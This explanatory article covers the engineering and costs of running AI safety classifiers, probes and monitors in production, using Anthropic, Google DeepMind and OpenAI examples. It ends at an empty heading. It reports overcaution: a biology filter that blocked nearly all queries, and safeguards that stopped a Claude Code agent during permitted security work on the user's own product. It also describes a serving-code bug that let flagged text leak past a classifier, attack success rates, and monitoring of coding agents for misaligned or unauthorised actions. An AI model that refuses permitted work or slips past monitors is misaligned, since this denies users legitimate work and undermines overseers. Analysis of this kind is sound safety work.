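# Turning research prototypes into production AI safety methods: the engineering work and its costs

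## From a published method to a running system

An AI safety method makes an AI system less likely to cause harm, either by helping a user do something dangerous or by behaving in ways its makers did not intend. For language models, most such methods first appear in a research paper. The researchers write their own prototype code, test the method on a model that is often small, and report how much harmful behaviour it removed on a fixed set of questions. A method reaches production when it runs on a model that serves real users or becomes part of training a model that a company will release.

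Good research results don't guarantee that a method will be practical to run in production. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a prototype filter that withstood thousands of hours of attempted attacks but refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing power to be practical. Anthropic had to rework the filter before it had a version it could plausibly run.

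### Two families of method

Some safety methods act while a model is running, without changing its weights (the billions of numbers set during training). The most common is a safety classifier, a separate model that scores a prompt, a response or both for harmful content. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the answer, hands the request to a weaker model or saves the conversation for a person to review. An activation probe does a similar job with a much smaller classifier, which takes the model's activations as input. These are the vectors of numbers that each layer of the model computes for every piece of text it processes. In steering, engineers add a fixed vector to the activations during generation to push the model towards some behaviour, such as refusing.

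The other family of methods, which includes safety fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, changes the model's weights. Developers apply these methods before release, and the released model costs the same per token to run as it would have without them.

The two families therefore spend money at different times. A classifier costs money on every request, but a team can retrain, replace or disable it without changing the main model. A flaw in the weights is harder to fix because the fix requires more training, which can disturb unrelated abilities. Anthropic's product line depends on this difference. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two products are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos.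 Selling one model on two sets of terms would be much harder if all of the protection were in the weights.

### How a model serves a request

When a user sends a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and usually puts the earlier conversation and the operator's instructions in front of them. The model then works in two phases.

In the first phase, prefill, all the prompt's tokens pass through the model's layers together. At each layer, the model computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query *q* with the keys *k* of that token and all earlier ones, then uses the results to take a weighted average of their values. The weight on token *i* is proportional to exp(*q* · *kᵢ* / √*d*), where *d* is the number of entries in each query or key. This lets a word late in the prompt depend on one near the start.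 Prefill ends with a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

Decode, the second phase, produces the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each new token goes back in as input and passes through all the layers before the model produces the next. The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change when later ones arrive, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and computes only those of the newest token. The wait before an answer starts comes mostly from queueing and prefill, and the speed at which the words then appear depends on decode.

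The cache takes up a lot of memory. Suppose a model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values per token, each made of 128 two-byte numbers. One token then needs 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs about 3.3 gigabytes. A safety classifier that runs as a second language model needs memory for its own weights, and for its own cache while it processes the same conversation.

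Decode is also inefficient for a single user. If the model has 70 billion weights at two bytes each, the chips must fetch 140 gigabytes from memory to produce one token. With 50 requests in the same pass, the same fetch produces 50 tokens. But requests start and finish at different times, so a fixed batch would have empty slots until its longest answer finished. Continuous batching solves this by letting requests join and leave at every step. The inference engine is the program that manages both the scheduling and the memory. vLLM and SGLang are two widely used open-source engines.

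Prototype code seldom has to handle production traffic. A researcher can run one prompt, stop at layer 40 and copy out the activations. In an inference engine, the same forward pass processes tokens from dozens of different users' conversations, some in prefill and some in decode, so capturing the right activations is an engineering job in itself.

However, a method designed around the inference engine can require little extra computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After Claude has responded, the system appends a short instruction asking the model to assess the conversation's safety. The conversation is already in the key-value cache, so the model only has to process the instruction and generate a few tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the check flagged 78% of the conversations that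 a stronger classifier had flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% therefore measures agreement between two automated systems. Because the assessment comes after the response, it is better suited to detecting misuse than to blocking a particular answer.

### How post-training changes a model

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a vast body of text. The pretrained model can continue a document but is a poor assistant. Post-training is all the training that comes after, and it includes most of the safety methods that change the model's weights.

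Post-training commonly starts with supervised fine-tuning. People or other models write example prompts with good answers, and training makes the model more likely to give those answers. For safety, the examples include dangerous requests paired with refusals. They also need to include harmless requests that look dangerous, paired with real answers. Otherwise, the model learns to refuse any request that mentions a topic such as poison.

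The next stage uses preference data because comparing answers is easier than writing good ones. The model produces two responses to a prompt, and a person or another model picks the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. In the standard formulation, the probability that response A beats response B is 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))), where *r* is the score. Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead means a probability of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices.

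The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a constraint, this process tends to find odd text that scores well but reads badly. Many implementations therefore subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point, and maximise *r* − β log(π/π₀). Here *r* is the reward model's score, π and π₀ are the probabilities of the response under the current and starting models, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Some algorithms skip the reward model and train directly on the preference pairs. For tasks such as programming, an automatic test can replace the reward model.

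During reinforcement learning the model has to generate an enormous number of responses, so large training runs include their own inference engine. Researchers can test a new preference algorithm by training one small model for one purpose, but a commercial run trains the same model on data for safety, coding, mathematics and much else, and the algorithm has to remain stable throughout.

### The code around the model

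Engineers knew before chatbots that a learned model is a small part of the product around it. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to describe the maintenance work that a team takes on when it builds quickly. They wrote that a mature system might turn out to be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which moves data into and out of general-purpose packages. These figures are an estimate from experience, not a count, and off-the-shelf tools now supply much of the glue code that teams once wrote by hand.

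Their explanation of why changes are expensive, the CACE principle ("Changing Anything Changes Everything"), has held up better. Suppose one system feeds another a slightly inaccurate signal, and the second system learns to compensate. If someone then corrects the signal, the second system gets worse. An activation probe is vulnerable to this problem because its input is another model's internal numbers. Any retraining of that model can shift those numbers, even if it improves the model.

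Sculley and colleagues list other problems familiar to anyone who has tried to install a research method. An input that existed in development is missing in production, so engineers find a substitute. Two features can't be used together because the combination is too slow. Experimental code stays in the live system after everyone has forgotten it. They cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because of obsolete code of this kind. They also warn that small-scale results rarely hold at full scale, and that teams facing deadlines are tempted to put the prototype itself into service.

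### From offline test to upkeep

In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive counts on other firms adopting safety techniques once they are published (Amodei, 2026). A firm that adopts a published technique receives an idea, some measurements and perhaps some code, but it still has to take the method through its own offline test, shadow deployment, launch and upkeep.

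The offline test, which uses stored data, is closest to what a paper already contains. A company has to choose a single threshold for its classifier, whereas a paper can report how well a classifier separates harmful from harmless text across all possible thresholds. The company also needs harmless examples that resemble its own traffic, including the long conversations, pasted code and mixed languages that public test sets tend to lack.

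In a shadow deployment, the filter runs on live traffic and the system records its decisions without acting on them. Engineers learn what share of real requests it flags, how much delay it adds at the busiest hour and whether it crashes. Reviewers can check a sample of the flags to see how many were mistakes. Engineers can't yet learn how customers or attackers will react, because the filter hasn't blocked anything.

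Before launching a filter, a company must decide what happens when it fires, a question that a paper can leave open. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic's launch announcement of June 2026, describes separate classifiers for misuse in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in distillation, the practice of copying a model's abilities by training another on its outputs. When one fires, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic tuned the classifiers cautiously and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Because that figure includes both justified and mistaken flags, it does not show how many harmless users lost access to the better model. The company also began keeping all traffic on models of this class for 30 days, partly to find false positives, which required rules on deletion and a log of every time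 a person opened the data.

Maintenance began almost immediately, because Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes the repair, which took several weeks. Staff rewrote the rules on forbidden and permitted content, asked internal and external experts to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules, then retrained and rechecked the classifier. In the company's own tests, biology-related fallbacks, in which another model takes over a flagged request, fell by about 85%. Much of that drop presumably came from the revised rules as well as from better detection. The post gives no comparable figure for harmful and dual-use requests and states only that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on them. By then the fallback model had also changed, from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, so a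 flag no longer had quite the same consequences as in June.

Methods that alter the weights follow a rougher version of this path. A team tries the method on a small model, then on a larger one, then within the full training run, and has to repeat these steps for the next model. A trained behaviour cannot run silently beside the answer, so the closest substitute for shadow deployment is to give the candidate model to testers or a small share of users and compare it with the current model.

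### When the filter holds up the model

In June Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with an overly broad biology classifier, explaining that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By late November the company had made the opposite choice. Amodei disclosed that it had paused the general release of its most capable new models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and that the pause had delayed some launches.

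It is unclear how much improvement would be enough. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the essay as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". The passage gives no detection rate, false-positive rate or test that would end the pause, and it doesn't specify whether the problem was missed misuse or false positives. The reference to more capable models suggests missed misuse, since a miss does more damage when the model can do more. But a company can always miss less by flagging more, as Anthropic did with biology. A cybersecurity filter that broad would interrupt a great deal of ordinary programming, which is much of what Anthropic's customers pay for, so the problem may well have been how to catch more misuse without flagging too much legitimate work.

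The release pause is separate from the more widely reported delay, which moved the start of pretraining for Anthropic's next model from November to January. Rojas (2026) distinguishes the two in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* and reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to the dozens it had moved in the preceding months.

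## False alarms when a classifier reads all traffic

Almost everything people send to a commercial model is harmless. A safety classifier that reads all of it can classify nearly every request correctly and still interrupt many people who did nothing wrong.

Four measures describe its errors. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags; the rest are misses. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the classifier flags, whether rightly or wrongly. If *h* is the share of traffic that is harmful, then:

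flag rate = *h* × recall + (1 − *h*) × false-positive rate

Precision is the fraction of flagged traffic that is actually harmful, so it depends on how common harmful traffic is as well as on the classifier.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

A hypothetical service handles 100 million exchanges a day, where an exchange is one prompt and its response. One exchange in 100,000 is harmful, or 1,000 a day. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950 of these and misses 50. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also flags about 50,000 harmless exchanges, so its precision is 950 / 50,950, or just under 2%. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it flags about 380,000 harmless exchanges, and precision drops to 0.25%.

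Even if the classifier caught all 1,000 harmful exchanges, about 98% of its flags would still be wrong. For half the flags to be right, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one harmless exchange in 100,000.

The share of harmful traffic is an assumption here, and the result depends heavily on it. The classifier with the 0.05% rate would have a precision of about 66% if one exchange in 1,000 were harmful, but over 99.9% on a test set that was half harmful. High precision in a laboratory test is therefore a poor guide to precision in live traffic.

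False flags also add up over a session. If each harmless exchange has a probability *q* of a false flag, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag in *n* exchanges is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is 0.05%, a long coding-agent session of 200 exchanges has about a 9.5% chance of at least one false flag.

In practice the errors are not independent, because whatever makes a classifier misjudge one message, such as the subject or a pasted file, is usually still in the context when it reads the next. Suppose that 0.5% of sessions concern a subject the classifier handles badly, and that it falsely flags 10% of the exchanges in those sessions and no others. The average is still 0.05% per exchange, but only about 0.5% of the 200-exchange sessions contain a false flag, and each of those contains about 20. Most users would never notice the filter, but someone who regularly works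 on such a subject, perhaps a toxicologist, might find the product unusable.

Repetition also helps catch real misuse. A classifier with only 50% recall per exchange would have a 99.9% chance of flagging a user at least once over ten harmful exchanges, again assuming independence. That assumption is just as doubtful here, since an attacker who finds a wording that gets through will use it again.

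Developers can set the error limit for a whole session. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, did this for an activation probe that the developer Reflection AI built to detect cyberattacks. They chose thresholds at which the probe flagged at most 1%, or in a looser setting at most 5%, of the harmless sessions in their tuning data. They set the limit per session because a single false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

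### What Anthropic measured on live traffic

Anthropic has published refusal rates for seven versions of its Constitutional Classifiers. They are named after the "constitution", a list of plain-language rules that define permitted and forbidden content, which Anthropic uses to generate the training data. Most versions cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

| Version | Rate | How Anthropic measured it |
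|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype, CBRN | about 44% | Share of Claude.ai traffic refused |
| 2025 improved version, CBRN | about 1.74% | False-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic |
| 2025 improved version, chemical weapons only | 0.38 percentage points | Increase in refusals over the unguarded model, 5,000 conversations |
| Later build of the 2025 design, CBRN | 0.073% | Share of queries refused, first week after deployment |
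| Single classifier reading prompt and response together | 0.038% | The same |
| Two-stage cascade | 0.036% | The same |
| Cascade with an activation probe | 0.050% | Share of queries flagged in a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The best-known of these figures, 0.38%, amounts to 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Anthropic noted that the increase was not statistically significant. That doesn't mean the classifiers added no refusals, since a blocking classifier can only add them. If the classifiers caused all 19, a 95% confidence interval for the rate of added refusals runs from roughly 0.23% to 0.59%.

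*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Anthropic's follow-up paper, presents the 0.05% as a large improvement on the 0.38%. The improvement probably was large, but the two figures don't measure its size. The earlier figure looks worse partly because it counts conversations, each of which can contain many queries. But it comes from a filter for chemical weapons alone, and the 2025 methods gave a higher figure, 1.74%, with the broader CBRN constitution.

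The comparison table in the same paper lists 0.073%, not 0.38%, for the "last-generation" system. That row describes a later build with the same two-part design as in 2025, one classifier for prompts and another for responses. It guarded a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and had stricter thresholds. Anthropic set them so that the system refused 0.1% of a public set of conversations. In 2025 it had allowed refusals to increase by up to 0.5% on multi-turn conversations from that set, and by up to 5% on single questions. Anthropic does not explain the gap between 0.073% and 0.38%, but the tighter limits probably account for much of it.

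The final system's rate of 0.050% is a modest improvement on 0.073%, but slightly worse than the rates of the two versions in between. The final version cost less than those two and was more resistant to attack. There is also some doubt about the period measured, because the main text attributes the 0.050% to shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, whereas a caption in the appendix attributes all four of the later rates to the first week after deployment.

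### Why a flag rate is not a false-positive rate

The 0.05% from shadow deployment is a flag rate, which Anthropic defined as the proportion of queries refused. A shadow deployment refuses nothing, so here the rate is the proportion the system would have refused. Some of those queries may have been real attempts to get help with a weapon.

The false-positive rate can be much lower than the flag rate, but it can hardly be higher. In the hypothetical service, correct flags are so rare that the false-positive rate (0.050%) almost equals the flag rate (0.051%). If one exchange in 2,500 were harmful, correct flags at 95% recall would make up 0.038% of traffic, so a flag rate of 0.05% would imply a false-positive rate of only 0.012%. The flag rate would also rise if more attackers arrived, even if the false-positive rate stayed the same.

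People have to read a sample of the flagged exchanges and decide which flags were mistakes. They will disagree about some of them, because a student and someone with worse intentions can ask the same question about how a toxin works.

Rates this low also take a lot of data to measure. At 0.05%, a sample of 5,000 harmless exchanges would contain 2.5 false flags on average, and about one such sample in twelve would contain none. To estimate the rate to within about 20% at 95% confidence, engineers need around 100 false flags, and therefore about 200,000 harmless exchanges. Public test sets are rarely that large, but the hypothetical service handles that many exchanges in three minutes, which is a strong argument for shadow deployment.

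A classifier that raises no false alarms in a smaller test may still raise them in production. One of the classifiers that Alfano and colleagues tested flagged none of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, but the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate still extended to 0.12%. By the same formula, lowering that limit to 0.05% would take about 7,700 harmless sessions without a flag. The test would need to be larger still if many exchanges came from the same conversation, because 200 exchanges from one conversation provide much less information than 200 from different users.

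### Choosing a threshold

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more misuse but produces more false alarms. Developers commonly choose a tolerable false-alarm rate first, such as 0.1%. They run the classifier on a large set of ordinary conversations and set the threshold at the score that only 0.1% of them exceed. They then measure recall at that threshold on a separate set of attacks.

Anthropic took the ordinary conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversation logs. In 2025, it set two thresholds, one for prompts and one for responses. It tried many pairs and kept the one with the highest recall on its attack data, subject to the WildChat limits described above and a third limit. The third limit was an increase of at most 5% on OR-Bench, a benchmark for over-refusal, which means refusing requests that a model ought to answer.

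WildChat only approximates a company's own traffic. Anthropic set both the later build of the 2025 design and the single classifier that followed it to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On live traffic they refused 0.073% and 0.038%, respectively. Both rates were of the expected order of magnitude, but the almost twofold difference between the systems could be seen only on live traffic.

A second approach is to weight each kind of error. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this for probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team minimised a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for misses and 2 for false alarms on benign security requests. An extra 0.1 percentage points of false alarms on ordinary traffic therefore counted as much as one extra percentage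 point of misses. The team wanted almost never to flag ordinary prompts, but found it acceptable to flag a harmless security question occasionally. The weight of 2 affected only the overall test score, because the data for choosing thresholds contained no benign security requests.

The weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses apply to rates, not to individual errors. Because the hypothetical service has far more harmless traffic than harmful traffic, one percentage point of false alarms is a million exchanges, while one percentage point of misses is ten. One missed attack therefore counts as much as 10,000 false alarms, even though the false alarm rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

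The team had at first given misses a weight of 1. False alarms were lower, but the probes missed so many attacks that the team raised the weight to 5. The effect on the probe design that it chose for further experiments was large:

| Test data | Weight of 1 on misses | Weight of 5 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 0.21% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on short benign security requests | 2.01% | 6.71% |
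| Misses on short attack requests | 16.71% | 8.58% |
| Misses on attacks spread over several turns | 39.38% | 26.25% |
| Misses on attacks that another model had reworded | 69.61% | 42.46% |

The combined error score was 0.88% with the first weighting and 2.64% with the second, largely because the second counted misses more heavily. The two scores alone therefore can't be used to judge whether the change made the probe worse. A combined score is hard to interpret without its weights, which reflect a judgement about how much harm each type of error does.

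### Easy traffic and hard cases

The false-positive rate also depends on which harmless items the testers choose. In the *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), the Sing Team at the Chinese company Ant Group tested a probe on five sets of mostly mathematical, programming and general-knowledge questions. On the larger of its two main models, the probe flagged an average of 0.08% of the questions and 0.01% of the responses. The team warned that nobody had exhaustively checked these sets for unsafe content, so a few flags may have been correct. But a school arithmetic problem looks nothing like a request for a weapon, so a low rate on such questions is weak evidence of how often the probe would flag a chemist's harmless questions.

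At its looser setting, Reflection AI's probe flagged 18 of 3,217 benign coding sessions (0.56%) and 43 of 750 benign security requests (5.73%). The error rate was about ten times as high on the security requests, even though these were single requests and the coding sessions ran to as many as a million tokens, giving the probe far more opportunities to make a mistake. The stricter setting lowered the rates to 0.09% and 2.00%, but it also lowered recall on a matching set of 1,000 harmful requests from 78.7% to 67.6%.

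Alfano and colleagues found the same weakness in three general-purpose language models when they ran the same tests on them as classifiers. At the looser setting, the models flagged at most 0.09% of the coding sessions but between 2.27% and 3.33% of the security requests. The models scored each session as a whole, so their session figures are only roughly comparable with the probe's, but the pattern is the same. It reflects how similar defensive and malicious requests are, since someone defending a server and someone attacking it both want to know where it is vulnerable.

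Harmless chemistry conversations also trigger more false alarms than general traffic. The filter that added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on general traffic blocked 3.4% of 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. Its false-positive rate was 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26.05% on those from GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions. Anthropic suggested that the classifier lacked the expertise to judge advanced material, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness.

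More explicit rules about harmless content also help. Anthropic wrote a second list covering permitted topics, such as the chemistry of cooking or wastewater treatment, and generated training examples from it. Including these examples improved the detection of attacks by more than 40%. Harmless examples improve detection because they train the classifier to give harmless chemistry lower scores. Engineers can then lower the threshold, which catches more attacks without flagging more harmless chemistry. In early experiments, Anthropic also reduced false positives by identifying topics that one version refused too often and adding them to the next version's rules.

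### What a flag does, and to whom

The harm from a false positive depends on what the system does next. A block ends the answer, sometimes halfway through a sentence. A downgrade, like the fallback from Claude Fable 5 to an older model, still gives the user an answer, although perhaps a worse one. A flag that only sends the conversation to a reviewer doesn't interrupt the user, but it exposes private messages to a stranger and takes the reviewer's time. If each of the 51,000 daily flags in the hypothetical example took five minutes to review, the company would need about 530 people working eight-hour days.

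A review system therefore has to rank its flags. In Anthropic's self-assessment check, the model gives each conversation a priority score for human review, along with the type of harm, whether the model refused and a one-sentence explanation. Zhang and colleagues report results at a false-positive rate of 1%, which would mean a million false flags in 100 million harmless conversations. That rate would be intolerable for a filter that blocks conversations, but it can work for one that queues them for review, provided reviewers start with the highest scores.

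Users who are blocked repeatedly need a way to get an exemption, and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers them for security work. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for simple security problems in the engineer's own product. Claude found one and fixed it with a single line before the safeguards stopped the work. To apply for an exemption, the engineer would have had to submit identity documents, give up any special data retention arrangement and wait several business days, with no guarantee of approval.

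This is one angry account, and it doesn't identify the Claude model involved. But *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the post received more than 500 points on the forum Hacker News, which suggests that others recognised the problem. The version of Anthropic's usage policy that took effect on 12 November 2026 expressly allows security research on one's own systems and states that a real-time block does not in itself mean that the user broke the rules. The engineer was apparently doing permitted work but couldn't finish it with Claude and, according to Cornelißen, completed the analysis with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model.

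techtipsy argues that such filters burden honest users while criminals simply choose models without safeguards. The argument has force wherever an unguarded model can do the same task. It has much less where the guarded model is clearly more capable, since that extra ability is what the filter is there to protect. Either way, the burden is uneven. A rate of 0.05% across all users can be a rate of several per cent for people who work in security or chemistry, and some of them are doing the work that makes everyone else safer.

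A precision of 2% can still be acceptable. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth flagging any exchange with a probability of being harmful above 1 / (*k* + 1). In the example with a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the filter interrupts about 53 harmless exchanges for each harmful one it stops. Most people would accept that if the harmful exchange would have helped someone make a nerve agent. At a rate of 0.38%, the filter interrupts about 400 harmless exchanges for each harmful one, and many people would still accept it.

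Two things weaken this case. The ratio of 53 to 1 is an average, and the additional flags from lowering a threshold are usually less accurate than the ones the system already had, so a developer deciding whether to lower it further should look at the additional flags alone. Stopping one exchange also seldom stops an attack. Anthropic argued in its 2025 paper that a novice would need detailed and reliable answers to the great majority of questions in a long process before a model gave significant help with a weapon. One answer that the classifier misses may therefore do little harm, but an attack method that works on nearly every question could do a great deal.

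That is a reason to be strictest about known attacks that work reliably. Anthropic did something like this when Fable 5 returned in July 2026. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, in more than 99% of cases, a new classifier blocked the technique that had prompted US export controls. That figure is the classifier's recall on one technique and doesn't measure how many harmless requests it also blocks.

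The case for tolerating false alarms is strongest for chemical and biological weapons, where the worst outcome is mass death and few people have a legitimate need for the most dangerous details. It is weaker in cybersecurity, where, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests closely resemble common and valuable defensive ones. A filter strict enough to stop most attackers would also keep interrupting people trying to fix the same vulnerabilities.

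## The compute and delay that classifier models add

A classifier with few false alarms can still be too slow or too expensive to run on every request. When Anthropic designed its first Constitutional Classifiers, it required them to add only reasonable compute and delay and to preserve streaming, in which the user sees the answer as the model writes it. The delay depends mostly on where the classifier runs in the path of a request, and the compute depends mostly on the classifier's size and how much text it processes.

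### Where a classifier can sit

A hypothetical model spends 0.5 seconds on prefill and then generates 50 tokens a second, so a 500-token answer takes another 10 seconds. Its classifier takes 0.2 seconds to score a prompt or a whole answer, and 0.05 seconds to score 20 tokens.

| Placement | First text appears after | What the classifier can stop |
|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 0.5 s | Nothing |
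| On the prompt, before prefill | 0.7 s | The whole answer |
| On the prompt, in parallel with prefill | 0.5 s | The whole answer |
| Alongside generation, releasing 20 tokens at a time | about 0.95 s | The rest of the answer |
| On the whole answer, before delivery | 10.7 s | The whole answer |
| After the fact | 0.5 s | Only later requests |

Running the prompt check in parallel with prefill adds no delay if the check finishes before prefill does. The system wastes some prefill on requests that it then blocks, but the waste is small if it blocks one request in a thousand. The main weakness of a prompt check is that it has to predict what the answer will contain.

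A classifier that runs alongside generation must score the answer as fast as the model writes it. Processing one token at a time is as inefficient as decoding for a single user. Scoring 20 tokens in one pass is more efficient, but the user waits longer for each piece of text. The system can instead show tokens immediately and stop the stream when the classifier flags the text, but by then the user has already read the last few words.

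The code that cuts the stream has to work exactly as designed. During the attack tests on Anthropic's prototype, one participant appeared to have defeated the classifiers completely because an error in the serving code let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. At 50 tokens a second, that is about two and a half seconds of text.

Holding back the whole answer until the classifier has checked it avoids partial leaks and needs only one classifier pass, but it removes streaming. That may not matter for a program that processes documents overnight, but few people would accept a ten-second blank screen in a chat.

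A monitor that only reports afterwards doesn't delay the user, so it can run when chips are idle and can be a large model that reasons at length. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes one that reviewed OpenAI's own agents after their sessions ended. OpenAI built it with GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reasons before it answers. The monitor examined the agents' tool use and internal reasoning for conduct that conflicted with the user's intent or with company rules, and sent suspicious cases to people.

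By the time such a monitor runs, an agent may already have deleted a file or sent a message. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published seven months later, states that the aim is to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. It covers misaligned behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents, and lists five parts of the company's internal monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. The order suggests that the checks that need the fewest resources run first. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists blocking safeguards and monitoring as separate measures, and a company can set a different limit on delay for each.

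### The first design and its 23.7%

Both classifiers in Anthropic's 2025 design were fine-tuned language models. The response classifier scored each answer as the model wrote it, without access to the prompt.

The output classifier has to judge an unfinished text. After each token, an added output layer estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and training compares each of these estimates with the label of the complete answer. In service, the system stops the stream as soon as one estimate crosses the threshold, so only the highest estimate so far matters. Training on that running maximum worked better, but it could be unstable because each example then adjusted the model through a single token. Anthropic therefore blended the two:

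(1 − ω) × *p*ₜ + ω × max(*p*₁, …, *p*ₜ)

Here *p*ₜ is the estimate after token *t*. The weight ω starts at 0, which gives the ordinary per-token estimate, and rises steadily to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The classifier also stores its intermediate results, so it doesn't reprocess the answer each time a token arrives.

In tests on a sample of the attacks people had tried against the prototype, 14% succeeded when the model's safety training was the only defense. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

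The prototype's classifiers were versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same model they guarded. As Kramár and colleagues point out, a monitor as capable as the model it watches can double the cost of the service. For the improved version, Anthropic switched to a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Smaller classifiers were less robust in Anthropic's experiments, but more training data and more varied rewording of that data helped make up for the loss.

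The improved version of the classifiers made Claude 3.5 Sonnet 23.7% more expensive to run than it was without them. If cost is proportional to hardware, a company serving the model on 1,000 chips would need about 237 more for the classifiers. Anthropic reports that the classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%.

Anthropic estimated the 23.7% from a random sample of Claude.ai queries, applying an estimated cost to each input and output token and assuming an efficient implementation that reused cached prompts. The percentage also depends on how much the guarded model costs to run. The same classifiers would add only about 12% to a model that cost twice as much, though they would use just as many chips.

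### Reading answers together with prompts

Some answers can be recognised as harmful only when read with the question, so Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens with the prompt as context. It needed no special training because the existing prompt classifier already worked well in this role.

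The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the system it replaced, mainly because it used Haiku for everything, while the earlier system scored answers with a smaller model. Rereading the prompt added less compute because the classifier can keep the prompt in its cache.

Anthropic then made two further changes that each reduced the compute required. It put a less compute-intensive classifier in front of the exchange classifier, and later replaced the added classifier with an activation probe.

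| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Rate per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation: separate prompt and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Cascade with a probe as its first stage | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

A vulnerability counted as serious if a single attack obtained answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Each of those answers had to score at least half as high for harmful detail as an unguarded model's answer.

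Two vulnerabilities are too few to establish a rate. If the exchange classifier had been as vulnerable as the last-generation system, a result at least this favourable would still have occurred about one time in four. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems together, all of which score answers in context. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the last generation, and chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in 20. The counts are too small to rank the three newer systems. Anthropic also changed the guarded model, the rewards and half of the questions between some of the tests, so the rates are not strictly comparable.

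### What "40 times cheaper" compares

Anthropic's headline figure, a 40-fold reduction in added compute, compares the final system with the exchange classifier, which adds the most compute of the four systems (150 / 3.5 ≈ 43). The reduction is about 29-fold compared with the last-generation system and about 8-fold compared with the two-stage cascade.

The same paper reports a 100-fold reduction in compute, compared with running one small classifier on every exchange, in an offline test on stored conversations. Almost all the compute in such a cascade goes to its second stage, so a 100-fold reduction means that the probe escalated only about 1% of those conversations. On live traffic it escalated about 5.5%, which makes the reduction about 18-fold.

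All of these figures compare one set of classifiers with another, so a relative cost of 3.5 means 3.5% of the compute that the last-generation classifiers used, not 3.5% of the compute that Claude uses. If those classifiers had added 23.7% to the guarded model's compute, the final system would add about 0.8%. This is a rough estimate, because the last-generation system in the table is a later build than the one measured at 23.7%, and it guarded a different model.

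### The arithmetic of a cascade

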